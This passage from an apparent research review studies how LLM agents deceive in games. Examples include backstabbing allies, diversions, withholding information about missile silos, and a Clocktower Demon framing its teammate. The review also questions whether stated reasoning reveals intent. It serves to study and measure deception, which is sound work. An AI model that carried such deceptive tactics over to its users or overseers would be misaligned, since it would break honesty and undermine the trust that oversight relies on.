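Most of the records needed to measure deception exist, because the model writes out its reasoning and gives a cooperation command on every turn. The clearest sign of deception would be a turn on which the model plans in its reasoning to attack a partner but gives the command to maintain the alliance. An agent that gives the command to end cooperation before it fires has at least stopped claiming to be an ally. Attacking an ally isn't deceptive in itself, because both partners know that only one tank can win.

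Some studies have only the announcements and the actions. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) examined a sustainability game in which agents declare what they will do next turn and can attack each other. It sorted the declarations into five kinds:

- honest peace: the agent declares peace and does not attack
- honest threat: it attacks the target it announced
- bluff: it announces an attack and does not attack
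- diversion: it announces one target and attacks another
- backstab: it signals peace and then attacks

Declarations were false 44% of the time when agents had no permission to lie, and 65% when they had it. Most of the increase came from diversions, which rose from 17% to 34%. The paper calls every mismatch between declaration and action a lie, but an agent that announces an attack and then holds back may have changed its plan because its target grew stronger. The five categories would suit Stage 6 well if the tester also checked what the agent was planning when it made each declaration.

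### A misleading ally in StarCraft

The closest combat test is SMAC-Talk, which Sol and Najjaran published in June 2026. A separate agent controls each StarCraft soldier and can send messages to allies that see that soldier. The messages arrive one step later. Teams of five or ten fight an equal number of enemies controlled by the game's built-in AI at its easiest setting.

In the deception scenarios, the team gets one extra ally that moves and talks but never fights. Its instructions are to stay close to the others, copy the style of their messages and mislead them. It may invent enemies, recommend bad tactics or lie about its next move. It must not deliberately get in its teammates' way or mention prompts and system instructions, so it can do harm only through plausible talk about the battle. In half of these scenarios, the prompt warns the other agents that one teammate may be deceptive,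 but the deceiver doesn't know whether they have been warned.

Sol and Najjaran used four sizes of the open model Qwen3.5, from 4 billion to 122 billion parameters, and three types of agent. The zero-shot agent chose an action without explaining it. The ReAct agent filled in a fixed reasoning template that included tactical advice. The reasoning agent reasoned freely for up to 1,024 tokens before acting. Each combination of model size and agent type played 100 battles per scenario. The reasoning agent usually did best. Its win rates with a deceiver on the team were as follows.

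| Model size | 5 fighters, warned | 5 fighters, not warned | 10 fighters, warned | 10 fighters, not warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 14% | 25% | 21% | 10% |
| 9B | 38% | 29% | 26% | 18% |
| 27B | 43% | 20% | 30% | 16% |
| 122B | 41% | 10% | 26% | 13% |

The warning made a large difference to the two biggest models. For the 122B model in the smaller battle, the gap between results with and without a warning was 31 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 11 points. The other types of agent gained less consistently. At the same model size, the zero-shot agent won 38% of the smaller battles with a warning and 24% without, but the ReAct agent won 17% with a warning and 20% without. The ReAct agent often did badly with honest messages too. With the 9B model, it won 18% of its five-against-five battles when teammates couldn't talk and 1% when they could, and the researchers don't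 know why.

Sol and Najjaran conclude that larger models are better at resisting deception. The table supports only the narrower claim that larger models make better use of a warning. Without a warning, the largest model won only 10% of the smaller battles, while the smallest model won 25%. In the larger battles, there was no clear trend with model size.

One possible reason is that the deceiver appears to run on the same model as its teammates, so teams running larger models also faced a more capable deceiver. A tester could check this by using the same deceiver with every team. If the 122B team still did worst without a warning, it would probably be too trusting.

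These win rates also can't show how many battles the lies cost. The researchers caution against comparing them with the ordinary battles, because the extra ally changes the fight even if it says nothing, perhaps by drawing enemy fire. Two more conditions would help:

- **A silent extra ally.** The difference between this and the unwarned condition would be the cost of the lies.
- **An honest extra ally, with a warning.** Agents may respond to a warning by ignoring everyone. If so, a warned team should do worse than an unwarned one when the extra ally is reporting real enemies.

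SMAC-Talk tests how well a team copes with a liar. It can't show whether a model would choose to lie, because the deceiver is instructed to lie. Sol and Najjaran didn't report which lies worked. A tester with the logs could check how often teammates moved towards enemies that didn't exist.

### Deceiving by movement

A tank can mislead an opponent without sending a message, for example by driving towards one base to draw defenders away from another. *HLSMAC* has twelve StarCraft scenarios based on the Thirty-Six Stratagems, a classical Chinese collection of ruses. In one, eight vehicles and six marines are attacking the player's undefended base, and the player's seven soldiers are too far away to save it. The solution is to attack the enemy's base instead. The attackers turn back to defend it, but the vehicles are faster than the marines, so they arrive in separate groups that the soldiers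 can defeat one at a time.

Four language models attempted each scenario three times at each of three levels of help, and won only 3 of the 432 games. At the highest level, the prompt contained the expected solution, so in those games the models can't have failed for lack of the idea. One scenario calls for a diversion in the east followed by an attack in the west. Gemini 2.5 Pro launched both at once, which left the enemy no time to respond to the diversion. The harness may also have contributed to the failures, since the researchers suspect that it lost information when converting the game into text and the text back into actions.

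A win in *HLSMAC* is not evidence of deception. A program called RIIT, which had learned the game through practice, won 93% of its games in one scenario, but the replays showed that it hadn't used the intended stratagem. *HLSMAC* has no score for deception, but it proposes having the game raise a flag, "enemy_lured", whenever the enemy falls for a lure.

Even that flag wouldn't show deception in the full sense. The enemies in the base scenario follow a script that sends them home as soon as a soldier approaches, so the manoeuvre triggers a rule without giving anyone a false belief. In tank battles, models control the opposing tanks, so testers could check a defender's reasoning for the expected attack that drew it away. They should check the attacker's reasoning too, since an abandoned attack looks the same as a feint.

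### Recording the plan before the promise

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, recorded what agents intended before they spoke. Groups of five agents played ten rounds of six simple games. Each round had three stages:

1. Each agent privately writes down the action it intends to take and what it will announce.
2. The agents announce their actions publicly, one after another.
3. Each agent sees all the announcements and privately chooses its real action.

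After each round, the agents see what everyone did and rate how far they trust each other, from 1 to 5.

An agent breaks a commitment when its action differs from its announcement. The break is premeditated if the agent had already planned to announce one thing and do another:

premeditation rate = broken commitments already in the plan / all broken commitments

If an agent breaks 40 commitments and had planned 30 of those breaks, its premeditation rate is 75%. The published formula and its explanation give different results when an agent plans one action, announces another and plays a third. For example, in a game with actions from 0 to 5, an agent might plan to play 3, announce 5 and then play 1. This is premeditated under the formula but not under the explanation, because the agent didn't play the action it had planned. This can't happen in games with only two actions, which include the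 games with the highest rates.

The three models tested, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6, broke commitments far more often in some games than in others. When every agent in a group ran the same model, Claude's rate ranged from 0% to 61.9% across games, GPT-5.2's from 15.3% to 96.7% and Llama's from 10.2% to 98.6%. Testing with only one game could have made any of them look honest or dishonest, depending on the game chosen.

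In the games where agents broke their word most often, premeditation rates were above 90%. GPT-5.2 was an exception in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where everyone loses unless one player makes a sacrifice. Only 4.5% of its broken promises there were planned, so it mostly changed course after hearing the others.

The Diner's Dilemma shows why the effect on the listener matters. Five diners split a bill, and each orders a cheap or an expensive meal. All of them do better if everyone orders cheap, but each gains by ordering expensive. GPT-5.2 and Llama both broke their commitments in more than 96% of cases. The GPT-5.2 agents ordered expensive meals, earned 2.00 points each and gave each other trust ratings close to 1, so their false announcements are unlikely to have fooled anyone. The Llama agents announced expensive meals but ordered cheap ones, so their false announcements harmed nobody, and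 they earned 2.99 points each.

False announcements did work when one Llama agent joined four Claude agents. Llama tended to order the cheap option when the Claude agents announced that they would, but they then ordered the expensive one. Llama averaged 0.02 points a round, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62.

Honesty can also improve without any improvement in cooperation. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played together, both began by announcing cheap meals and ordering expensive ones about 90% of the time. By the fourth round, they still ordered expensive meals but announced them truthfully, so the broken-commitment rate had dropped to zero.

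### Silence as a strategy

The planning stage may have encouraged the premeditation it was meant to measure. The prompt instructed agents to maximise their outcome, then had separate questions about what they would do and what they would say, which suggests that the two could differ. The harness also showed agents their plan before they made an announcement and before they acted.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues tested this concern in *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, using a simulation in which GPT-5.4 agents gather resources. The agents received their goals as a story and could send free-form messages, and no prompt mentioned deception or strategy. The researchers still classed 21.65% of messages as deceptive when the agents' goals conflicted and 28.65% when their goals were fully aligned.

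Agents with competing goals had about four premeditated rounds for every impulsive one, and aligned agents had the reverse ratio. Between 61% and 93% of premeditated rounds contained no deceptive message, because the agents had planned to withhold information instead. Agents in the earlier games couldn't stay silent, because each had to announce something.

The two studies used different games and different versions of GPT, so the comparison doesn't prove that the earlier protocol created premeditation. A direct test would keep the game and model the same and vary only the planning stage. Some groups would write no plan, some would plan only their action, and some would also plan their announcement. If agents broke fewer commitments when they weren't asked to plan an announcement, then asking them to plan one contributed to the broken commitments.

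Surprisingly, agents with the same goal deceived each other more often than rivals did, partly because rivals talked less and hoarded resources. Some of the aligned agents' apparent deception may also have been error. An agent's plan doesn't show whether a false statement was an impulsive lie or an honest mistake, such as Claude Haiku 4.5's false reports about its barracks. Testers should therefore compare each impulsive falsehood with what the agent could see when it wrote the message.

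Silence is hard to score because agents leave most things unsaid. *Age of LLM*, which uses a two-player war game, compares how often players disclosed nuclear activity with how often they disclosed production in general. Players mentioned anything nuclear in only 14% of the messages they sent while building a missile silo, but announced about 41% of their production as a whole. In 36% of cases, the message sent with a new silo was calm talk about matters such as the economy. The paper doesn't claim that the models hid their silos on purpose, though nobody had told them to conceal anything. In tank battles, testers could similarly check whether an agent tells its ally about planned attacks on rivals more often than about moves towards the ally's own base.

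### Stated reasoning as evidence of intent

Most of these methods treat the agent's written reasoning as a record of its intentions. *Evolving Deception* (2026), for example, used agents' written reflections to tell deliberate deception from hallucination. In its basic condition, Gemini's reflections recorded a choice to deceive on 80% of turns, and Qwen's did so on 60%.

But a model's written reasoning is also output, and it may not reflect the process that produced the action. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this and call their premeditation rate self-reported. A close match between plan and action is also less impressive when the harness puts the plan back into the prompt, because the model may simply be continuing text it has just read.

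An agent's written reasoning is stronger evidence of deception than of its absence. If an agent writes that it will promise peace and then attack, and does both, the deception is very unlikely to be an accident. An agent whose reasoning never mentions deceiving anyone may still have done so, because a model doesn't necessarily write down everything that influences its choice.

Testers can find out whether a written plan affects what an agent does by editing the plan. They could replay a tank game from the turn when Green made its deal, changing Green's written plan from attacking Red to leaving Red alone. If Green attacks anyway, the plan was a poor guide to what it would do. As with edited messages, testers would need unedited replays for comparison.

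Researchers can also look for patterns in an agent's behavior across games instead of relying only on its plan. An agent that, in many games, reassures its ally only when the ally is about to leave its base is behaving as a deceiver would, regardless of what its reasoning contains.

### Three games built on deceit

Researchers have also tested models in games where players can hardly win without misleading someone. These studies used different models, rules and measures, which may explain why their results look contradictory.

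| Game | Models | How deceivers win | What the testers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among Us | Llama 3.2 | By killing crewmates and avoiding suspicion | Types of deceptive statement, and wins |
| So Long Sucker | Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 32B | By making alliances and betraying them in time | Wins, and contradictions between private notes and messages |
| Blood on the Clocktower | Leading models from 2026 | By keeping up a shared false story over several days | Ratings based on wins |

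In Among Us, most players are crewmates who carry out tasks on a map, and a few are secretly impostors who kill them. Players meet to discuss their suspicions and vote on whom to eject. For *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games with four to eight players. Of the statements they classed as deceptive, 91.2% were equivocation (vague, noncommittal talk), 2.2% were outright falsehoods and 0.7% were concealment. No type of deception was reliably linked to winning.

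Some of this equivocation may not have been deceptive. The researchers' example is a player who was near Storage but "didn't really see what happened", which an innocent player could say truthfully. Their classifier, a Gemini model, also labelled some statements by crewmates as equivocation, although crewmates have no role to hide. The same method can easily miss concealment, because a statement that leaves out a killing looks like any other unless the classifier's input includes the killing.

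Equivocation rose with the number of ejections, which the researchers interpret as a response to social pressure. Games with more ejections also tend to be longer, with more meetings and talk, which could produce the same pattern. Measuring equivocation per statement rather than per game would be a better test.

To win So Long Sucker, a game that John Nash and three other game theorists designed in 1950, a player must eventually betray its allies. In a January 2026 test, four models played 162 games. In short games of about 17 turns, GPT-OSS won 67% and Gemini won 9%. In games of about 54 turns, GPT-OSS won 10% and Gemini won 90%. Gemini often offered to hold other players' chips in an "alliance bank", promised to return them and then announced that the bank had closed.

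Gemini's rise in the longer games may be partly due to deception, which takes time to work. But GPT-OSS may also have lost track of the longer games, and win rates can't show which explanation is right. The private notes contradicted the public messages in 107 cases, but GPT-OSS never used the notes in the 146 games where it could have, so there is no record of what it intended. The opponents also mattered, since the alliance bank never appeared in 16 games among four copies of Gemini. Tank testers who want to study betrayal should play Stage 6 at two or more lengths, because the ranking at 80 turns may not hold at 200.

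Blood on the Clocktower resembles Werewolf, but players have special powers that give them information, some of it false. The good team tries to identify and execute the Demon, who leads the evil team and kills a player each night. For *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) ran 386 games in which copies of one model played the good team and copies of another played the evil team. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, rated about 430 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. With that gap, GPT-6 Astra would be expected to win about 92% of their games.

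The transcripts contain much better evidence of deception than the ratings. In one game, Astra's Demon was pretending to be the Investigator, a good character who learns who might be evil. An evil teammate privately suggested that the Demon accuse him, since he was expendable. The Demon did so, and the good players executed the teammate. One of them then used a power that confirmed he had been evil, and the Demon became the most trusted player. This example includes all four records: a private plan, a false public claim, an action that matched the plan, and a change in what the listeners believed.

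Another game shows how an agent can deceive by telling the truth. The good players had correctly identified the Demon, and a secretly evil player joined them in calling for his execution. She knew that she would become the Demon when he died. She also proposed that if the game continued after the execution, the players should next execute the player who claimed to be the Saint. He really was the Saint, and executing him would make the evil team win, but he agreed to her proposal. Her accusation against the Demon was true, so a classifier that detected only false statements would not have flagged it.

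The Among Us and Clocktower results probably differ mainly because Llama 3.2 is far weaker than the models in Patel's games. The rules also contribute. An impostor in Among Us can win by killing quickly and saying little, but an evil team in Clocktower has to answer questions over several in-game days and can plan its answers in private.

### Winning without deceiving

The Clocktower ratings combine games played on both teams, so Astra's lead could be due to better lying, better detection of lies or better reasoning in general. Mirakhor (2026), in the Carnegie Mellon master's thesis *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, separated these abilities by testing 21 models in more than 8,700 games of Among Us. Mirakhor asked the agents at fixed points in each meeting who they believed the impostor was, and could therefore measure how the discussion changed their beliefs.

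Crewmates' ratings correlated strongly with their skill at detecting impostors (0.81), but impostors' ratings correlated only weakly with their success at deceiving (0.22). Impostors' ratings correlated more strongly with survival (0.47), though survival still accounted for only about 22% of the variation. When models played against copies of themselves, all of them scored below zero for deceptive efficacy, even those that won often as impostors, so a high win rate does not necessarily indicate successful deception.

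The correlation of 0.22 is weak, but with about 20 models its 95% interval runs from roughly −0.25 to 0.60, so a moderate link is still possible. The consistently negative scores are better evidence that the impostors weren't winning by changing anyone's mind. Among the open models, larger ones were better at detection but not at deception. This may not hold for the newest models, given the elaborate schemes in Patel's transcripts, and it would be useful to measure beliefs in Clocktower as well.

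Tank testers could use the same method. After each message in Stage 6, the harness could have every agent estimate how likely each rival is to attack it within the next ten turns. The question should go to a separate copy of the prompt and the answer should stay out of later turns, because repeated questions about betrayal may lead an agent to expect it. If Green promises peace while already planning to attack, and Red's estimate for Green then falls, the deception worked. If Green wins without any change in Red's estimate, the win had some other cause.

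### What permission to bluff means

Bluffing in poker isn't dishonest in the ordinary sense, because all the players have accepted it as part of the game. Models have extensive knowledge of such games and may deceive because the role calls for it. *LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "magic circle" for this problem: the normal rules of social life are suspended inside a game, so behaviour there may not carry over to real use.

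Their own game tries to avoid this by setting the same rules in ten different scenes, such as a hospital and an insurance company, and by letting players choose in secret whether to cooperate or sabotage the group. A tester can then measure separately how often a model takes the deceptive role and how well it plays it. All 12 models tested were willing to deceive.

However, that choice is still a move in a game. The researchers set the points so that sabotage has an expected score 3 to 10 points higher, to make up for the risk of being caught. Sabotage is therefore a reasonable choice for a model playing to win, even when the scenario is set in a hospital.

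Evidence from outside games has a similar weakness. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) found more studies of strategic deception than of any other property it reviewed, but rated the overall case only "weakly plausible". In most of the studies, researchers had told the model to pursue a deceptive goal or steered it strongly towards one.

Testers can measure how much prompting a model needs before it deceives by adding instructions and incentives in stages. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) did this with a simulated stock trader. The simplest prompt gave the model only its role. Another added the aim of protecting a profit and a compliance check that would cancel the trade if the model's report revealed where its information came from. In a tank game, testers could start with only the rules, then add an instruction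 to win by any means, then permission to lie. Deception under the rules alone would be the most telling result, although the model could still have learned the strategy from its training text.

Bluffing in a game that invites it does not by itself show that an agent tends to deceive users. A test for that tendency needs a user, such as a human commander for each tank who is outside the contest and asks for an honest report every ten turns, including which promises the agent has made and whether it intends to keep them. An agent that lies to another player and tells its commander about the lie is using a tactic the game allows, but the rules would not excuse giving the commander a false account as well.

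## Checking that a high score means strategic skill

A test has construct validity if its score measures the ability it is meant to measure. GPT-6 Astra won 96 of its 100 games in the TextCraft tournament, but that doesn't by itself show that it is the best strategist. A model could get a similar record by recalling a standard opening, exploiting a bug or meeting opponents whose weaknesses happen to suit its play. Low scores can mislead too, since a model with a good plan may lose because it steers badly. The problem extends beyond games. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, found widespread gaps in construct validity.

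### Reading the game and giving orders

In the tank game, poor movement can easily be mistaken for poor strategy. GPT-4o mini steered almost perfectly when it drove alone but much worse once it had a teammate, so a good result in Stage 1 doesn't rule this out. A more direct check is to play Stage 5 twice, once with the model choosing every step and once with the model naming a destination and the game driving the tank there. If the score is much higher in the second version, steering was a large part of the problem.

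Artiles and colleagues tested how well models read the game text separately from how well they played. They took 40 observations (the text a player receives on one turn) from recorded TextCraft games and wrote five questions about each. Of the 200 questions, 106 asked for a fact stated in the text, such as how many soldiers the player had. The other 94 required one step of inference, such as working out which units could attack a particular enemy without moving. The correct answers came from the game engine's records. Nine models took the quiz, and the table lists five of them.

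| Model | Stated facts (of 106) | Inferences (of 94) | Tournament wins (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 106 | 94 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 105 | 93 | 76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 106 | 94 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 101 | 91 | 41 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 106 | 88 | 4 |

All nine scored between 96% and 100%. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered every question correctly and still won fewer than half its games, so trouble reading the text can't explain the gap between it and Astra.

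The researchers' further conclusion that the text interface doesn't limit the models is too strong for Haiku. The quiz tested only whether models could read the game, not whether they could write legal orders. Haiku could read the game but often couldn't operate it, and most of its tournament games followed the pattern of failed orders and a late army. In about 95% of the games with this pattern, at least a fifth of the turns brought a warning that an order had failed, and the first combat unit typically appeared only on turn 51.

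Every model took the quiz with high reasoning effort, but in the tournament Haiku played with reasoning off and Gemini 3.1 Pro played with low effort. These two models may therefore have read the game less accurately while playing than they did in the quiz. Playing without reasoning probably wasn't Haiku's main problem, since switching reasoning on made little difference to its results in later experiments.

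Small errors can also add up. Haiku got 6 of the 94 inferences wrong. If a good decision depended on ten such inferences and the errors were independent, Haiku would get all ten right only (88/94)<sup>10</sup>, or about 52%, of the time.

A model may also contain information that it doesn't use. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) studied three open models in games with hidden information, including a poker variant and a repeated game against an opponent whose habits the model had to work out. They compared each model's stated estimate of the hidden fact with the prediction of a linear probe, a simple statistical model trained to predict that fact from the language model's internal activity. The probe was more accurate in four of the five tasks.

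The researchers then worked out the best action according to the probe's estimate. It would have improved the model's payoff in about 95% of games, so the model contained useful information that it used poorly when choosing actions. The internal estimates also gave too much weight to the first and latest rounds and became less consistent over long games. A quiz about a single turn wouldn't reveal these problems. The three models are much weaker than Astra, and outsiders can't run the same test on Astra because OpenAI doesn't give them access to Astra's internal activity.

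Testers can look for a similar gap in tank battles without a probe. On selected turns, they could ask a separate copy of the model which base is in most danger, then check whether the playing copy's next command fits the answer. A model that identifies the base correctly but drives away from it has a different problem from one that can't identify the base.

### Learning a strategy or following a recipe

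A model can also play well by recalling a familiar game instead of working out what to do. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* gives an example from the Prisoner's Dilemma. One small model cooperated 2% of the time when the prompt named the game and 100% of the time when the prompt presented the same payoffs as a neutral task, so it was apparently responding to the name rather than the payoffs. The larger models almost always cooperated when the choices were called Cooperate and Defect. When the researchers renamed them Circle and Square, all the models mixed the two choices inconsistently.

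Changing a strategy game's rules would be a good way to test whether a model is relying on recall. In TextCraft, for example, testers could reverse the damage bonuses so that soldiers beat marauders. A model that works from the rules should then build a different army, while one that has memorised an opening will probably keep building marauders and lose.

A strategy is easier to study when the tester supplies it. For example, Haiku lost ten straight games to Claude Sonnet 5, then started winning with the help of a handbook of advice. To produce the handbook, Artiles and colleagues had Haiku play 48 practice games against four scripted opponents, in twelve rounds of four. After each round, a teacher model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read all the games so far and wrote a new handbook with at most eight pieces of advice.

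Haiku played twenty games against Sonnet with each of the handbooks from rounds 3, 6, 9 and 12, and won 5, 4, 7 and 11 of them. The paper highlights the last result, a 55% win rate. In a later experiment, Haiku won only 3 of 10 games with the same final handbook. Its combined record with that handbook is 14 wins in 30 games, which is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from 30% to 64%. Haiku clearly improved, but it may not be an even match for Sonnet.

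That later experiment also tested whether the practice games were necessary. The teacher wrote one handbook from the rules alone. Each handbook in the table was used in ten games against Sonnet from the same starting conditions.

| Handbook | What the teacher saw | Haiku's wins out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | The rules, but no games | 0 |
| Original | 48 practice games | 3 |
| Three rewrites | The same 48 games | 5, 4 and 7 |
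| Three full repeats | 48 new practice games each | 6, 5 and 5 |

Haiku won 35 of 70 games with the handbooks based on experience and none of 10 with the rules-only handbook. A difference that large is unlikely to be luck. However, the handbooks also differed in how definite their advice was. The plan in all seven handbooks based on experience was to train six to eight workers, start a barracks around turn 20 and build an army of marauders. The rules-only handbook recommended a mixed army and expanding "only when rich and secure", which left Haiku to judge when that was.

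Artiles and colleagues think a weak model does better with a specific plan, and their results fit that explanation. To separate the effect of specific instructions from that of lessons from experience, they would need to test an equally specific plan from a teacher that had seen no games. If Haiku also won about half the time with that plan, it had needed clear instructions more than lessons from experience. Some of the gain may also have come from fewer failed orders, because one of the eight pieces of advice in Haiku's final handbook was about checking that orders were legal.

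Haiku's improvement against Sonnet seems to come mostly from building marauders, which happened to suit this opponent. Sonnet opened with soldiers in almost every game and kept building them. Marauders have a range of four squares, compared with two for soldiers, and the damage bonuses also favour marauders. Haiku didn't have to discover this, because the handbook already recommended marauders.

With the same plan, Haiku won none of its 80 games against Claude Opus 5 in the main experiment. It began with the usual marauder opening, but Opus broke up the attack and Haiku had no second plan. In a side test, Haiku won 1 of 10 games against Opus with a different handbook.

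Haiku still deserves some credit, because it carried out the plan for dozens of turns against opponents it had never faced in practice. Its 55% therefore reflected the quality of Sol's plan, Haiku's ability to follow it and Sonnet's predictability.

The paper concludes that a teacher can give a weak model a strategy but not the ability to adapt it. The evidence is suggestive but comes from only two students. The other student, GPT-5.6 Luna, had a more flexible handbook, which advised matching its army to whatever the enemy was building. Luna won two games against Opus in the main experiment, both well after the opening. Luna is also a stronger model than Haiku, so it's unclear how much the flexible advice contributed.

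A simple follow-up would be to warn Sonnet that Haiku will build marauders. If Sonnet switched to strikers, which counter marauders, and Haiku kept building marauders anyway, Haiku's earlier wins would be poor evidence of strategic skill. If Haiku noticed the strikers and began training soldiers, the case for its strategic skill would be much stronger.

### Exploits and lucky wins

A model might also win by exploiting a bug in the game's code. To check for this, Artiles and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 independently review all 270 tournament games that involved the three top models. The reviewers also wrote scripts that compared orders and attacks with the recorded state of the game, and ran them on all 900 games. In the 270 games, they found no violations of the rules on resources, damage, terrain, range or speed, and no model that relied on a bug.

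Astra reviewed its own wins, and Fable 5.2 reviewed those of its predecessor, Fable 5.1. That would be a serious weakness if the audit had relied on their opinions alone, but it also used scripts, so this is much less of a concern. The replays are public, so anyone can repeat the checks. The players also had little opportunity to find bugs, because they couldn't see the engine's code and kept no memory between games.

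Checking for broken rules can't show whether a legal strategy is too strong. Astra won 93 games with a marauder-led opening and lost four with a similar one. A tester might reasonably suspect that marauders are overpowered in version 1.0.0 and that Astra won mainly because it noticed this. Fable's results are evidence against this, because it won most of its games with other armies and beat Astra three times with strikers. The developers have since rebalanced the units, so they could rerun some of Astra's matches on the newer version. If Astra still won nearly all of them, but with a different army, its skill would be harder to dispute.

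Lucky wins need a different check, because playing more games reduces sampling error but doesn't show whether a model had good reasons for its moves. Lin, Roberts and colleagues (2025) therefore scored the reasoning as well as the result in *GAMEBoT*. They tested 17 models on eight games, including Connect Four, Texas hold'em and Pong, and broke each decision into two or three smaller questions that a program could answer exactly.

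In Surround, for example, each player steers a growing line and tries to make the other crash. Before moving, the model has to answer three questions:

1. What is in each of the four neighbouring squares?
2. Which moves are possible?
3. Does each move lead to a safe path of at least ten empty squares?

A program calculates the right answers and compares them with the model's. The reasoning score, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the average over all the questions. The outcome score for a win-or-lose game is wins minus losses, divided by the number of matches. A model with 12 wins, 2 draws and 6 losses would score (12 − 6) / 20, or 0.3. If a model had a high outcome score but a reasoning score near zero, its wins would be weak evidence of strategic skill.

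Lin and colleagues found that the reasoning scores predicted the outcomes well, which suggests that most wins weren't due to luck. But their prompts taught the models strategies from human experts, so a high reasoning score partly reflects a model's ability to follow the strategies it was given. Models designed to reason at length received looser instructions than the others, which complicates comparisons between the two kinds.

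The method would work well for tanks, because many of the important questions have exact answers. A program can calculate whether a shot fired from the tank's current position would hit, or which enemy could reach the base soonest. Such a program could have caught the apparent mistake in the printed Stage 7 turn, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet attributed a missed shot to distance when the target was probably outside the line of fire. The method couldn't grade judgements such as whether to trust an ally, because a program can't calculate the right answer.

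### Seeking allies in a battle royale

A model may also lose because it isn't inclined to play the way that wins. Liang (2026), in *A Robot is Sprinting Towards You*, put eleven models into a battle royale, a game where everyone fights until one player is left. Each model controlled one character on a map with weapons, armour, cars and a shrinking safe zone. The players knew each other only by letters. Between games, each could edit two files, one describing its personality and one with notes on how to play.

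Grok 4.1 Fast won 13 of the 30 games (43%), and Claude Sonnet 4.6 came next with 5. Claude kept asking the other players to team up and telling them where it was, although only one player could survive. Liang concludes that Grok is best at winning a battle royale, but that people would want Claude for most real uses.

Thirty games is a small sample for eleven players. If all were equally good, each would win about 9% of the time. Grok's true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 61%, so it was almost certainly better than average under these conditions. Claude's could be anywhere from 7% to 34%, so its second place could easily be luck. The games also weren't independent, because they all used the same map and the models carried their notes forward. One useful early note could have helped a model in every later game.

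Liang works for OpenRouter, which sells access to models from many developers. The article emphasises the cost per win, which was $0.97 for Grok and $26.78 for Claude. OpenRouter sells access to both models, so it has no obvious reason to favour one, but it benefits when readers take an interest in such comparisons.

Claude's behaviour doesn't show that it was bad at strategy, or even that the alliances made it lose games. It might have won less often without them. Liang didn't vary the instructions, as O'Neill and colleagues did when they found that their agents could win more often by using deception. A tester could remind every model that any alliance must eventually end. If Claude then stopped announcing its position and won far more games, its original score would reflect how it tends to play more than a lack of ability. A version in which the last two players share the win would also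 be useful, because looking for an ally would then make sense.

The choice of measure also affects how models rank. GPT-5.4 killed 38 opponents, more than any other model, but won only two games.

A tendency that looks like a weakness in one test can earn a model the top score in another. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 1,535 high-stakes scenarios, each built on a simple two-player game. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state faces the same choice. It scored models by how often their choices produced the best total result for both sides. In the scenarios based on the Prisoner's Dilemma, Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated 98% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast only 2%. Claude 4.5 Opus had the best overall score, and Grok, the winner of the battle royale, came second to last.

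The two studies used different Claude models, so this isn't an exact reversal, but it shows why a ranking should include a description of the behaviour that earned points. Cobben and colleagues also found no clear relationship between the models' capability and their performance on this measure.

### The same game in different words

If a model cooperates because it is generally cooperative, rewording the game shouldn't change its choices much. Cobben and colleagues tested this by presenting their dilemmas as stories, as stories with numerical payoffs, and as payoffs with no story.

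Adding numbers to the stories made many models more selfish. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken (a game where the worst outcome comes when neither player backs down), the share of choices that were best for the two players together fell by 10.6 percentage points on average. This share fell by 15 to 30 points for several models, hardly changed for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and rose for Grok 4.1 Fast. Removing the stories had a much larger effect. With stories, the models cooperated in 47% of the Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios on average, but with bare payoffs they defected about 91% of the time.

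The order of the options can affect a score. In one of the games, two copies of a model had to choose the same option without communicating. They succeeded 85% of the time, but shuffling the options lowered this by 10.5 points on average, so part of their success came from both choosing whatever was listed first. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* found that changing the scale of the payoffs also affected cooperation, even though the players' incentives stayed the same.

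*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) is a partial counterexample. Its players decided how much to contribute to a common fund, first under technical rules and then in a story about a community project. The paper concludes that the wording did not significantly change the core behaviour. That is fair for Llama 3.3 70B, which contributed about 94% of its tokens in both versions. For o1-mini, however, the share of free riders fell substantially in the story version, from 69% to 46%, though it remained much less cooperative than Llama.

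A comparison that holds up under several wordings is therefore more trustworthy than any single rate. This applies to tests of honesty too. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* lists as a limitation that its results depend on the model and on how it was prompted. For a tank game, a tester could keep the map and rules but describe the tanks as delivery robots and the bases as depots. If a model betrayed its allies in the tank version but kept its promises in the robot version, the original result partly reflected the model's associations with war games.

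### From games to ordinary work

People usually care about game results because they hope to learn how a model will behave elsewhere. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether results in tank battles or other combat games predict how well models work together on ordinary tasks. The nearest evidence comes from *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, which used economic games with no combat.

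In that study, 41 open models played six games about sharing resources and effort, then worked in teams on scientific reports. Four teams of two or three agents took turns analysing a dataset and writing up the results, all drawing on one budget. Another model gave each report separate scores from 0 to 1 for accuracy, completeness and quality (for example, whether it used statistical tests).

The table shows how the predicted grades change when a measure of a model's behaviour in a game rises by one standard deviation, a typical difference between models. The researchers adjusted for model size and three tests of general ability.

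| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
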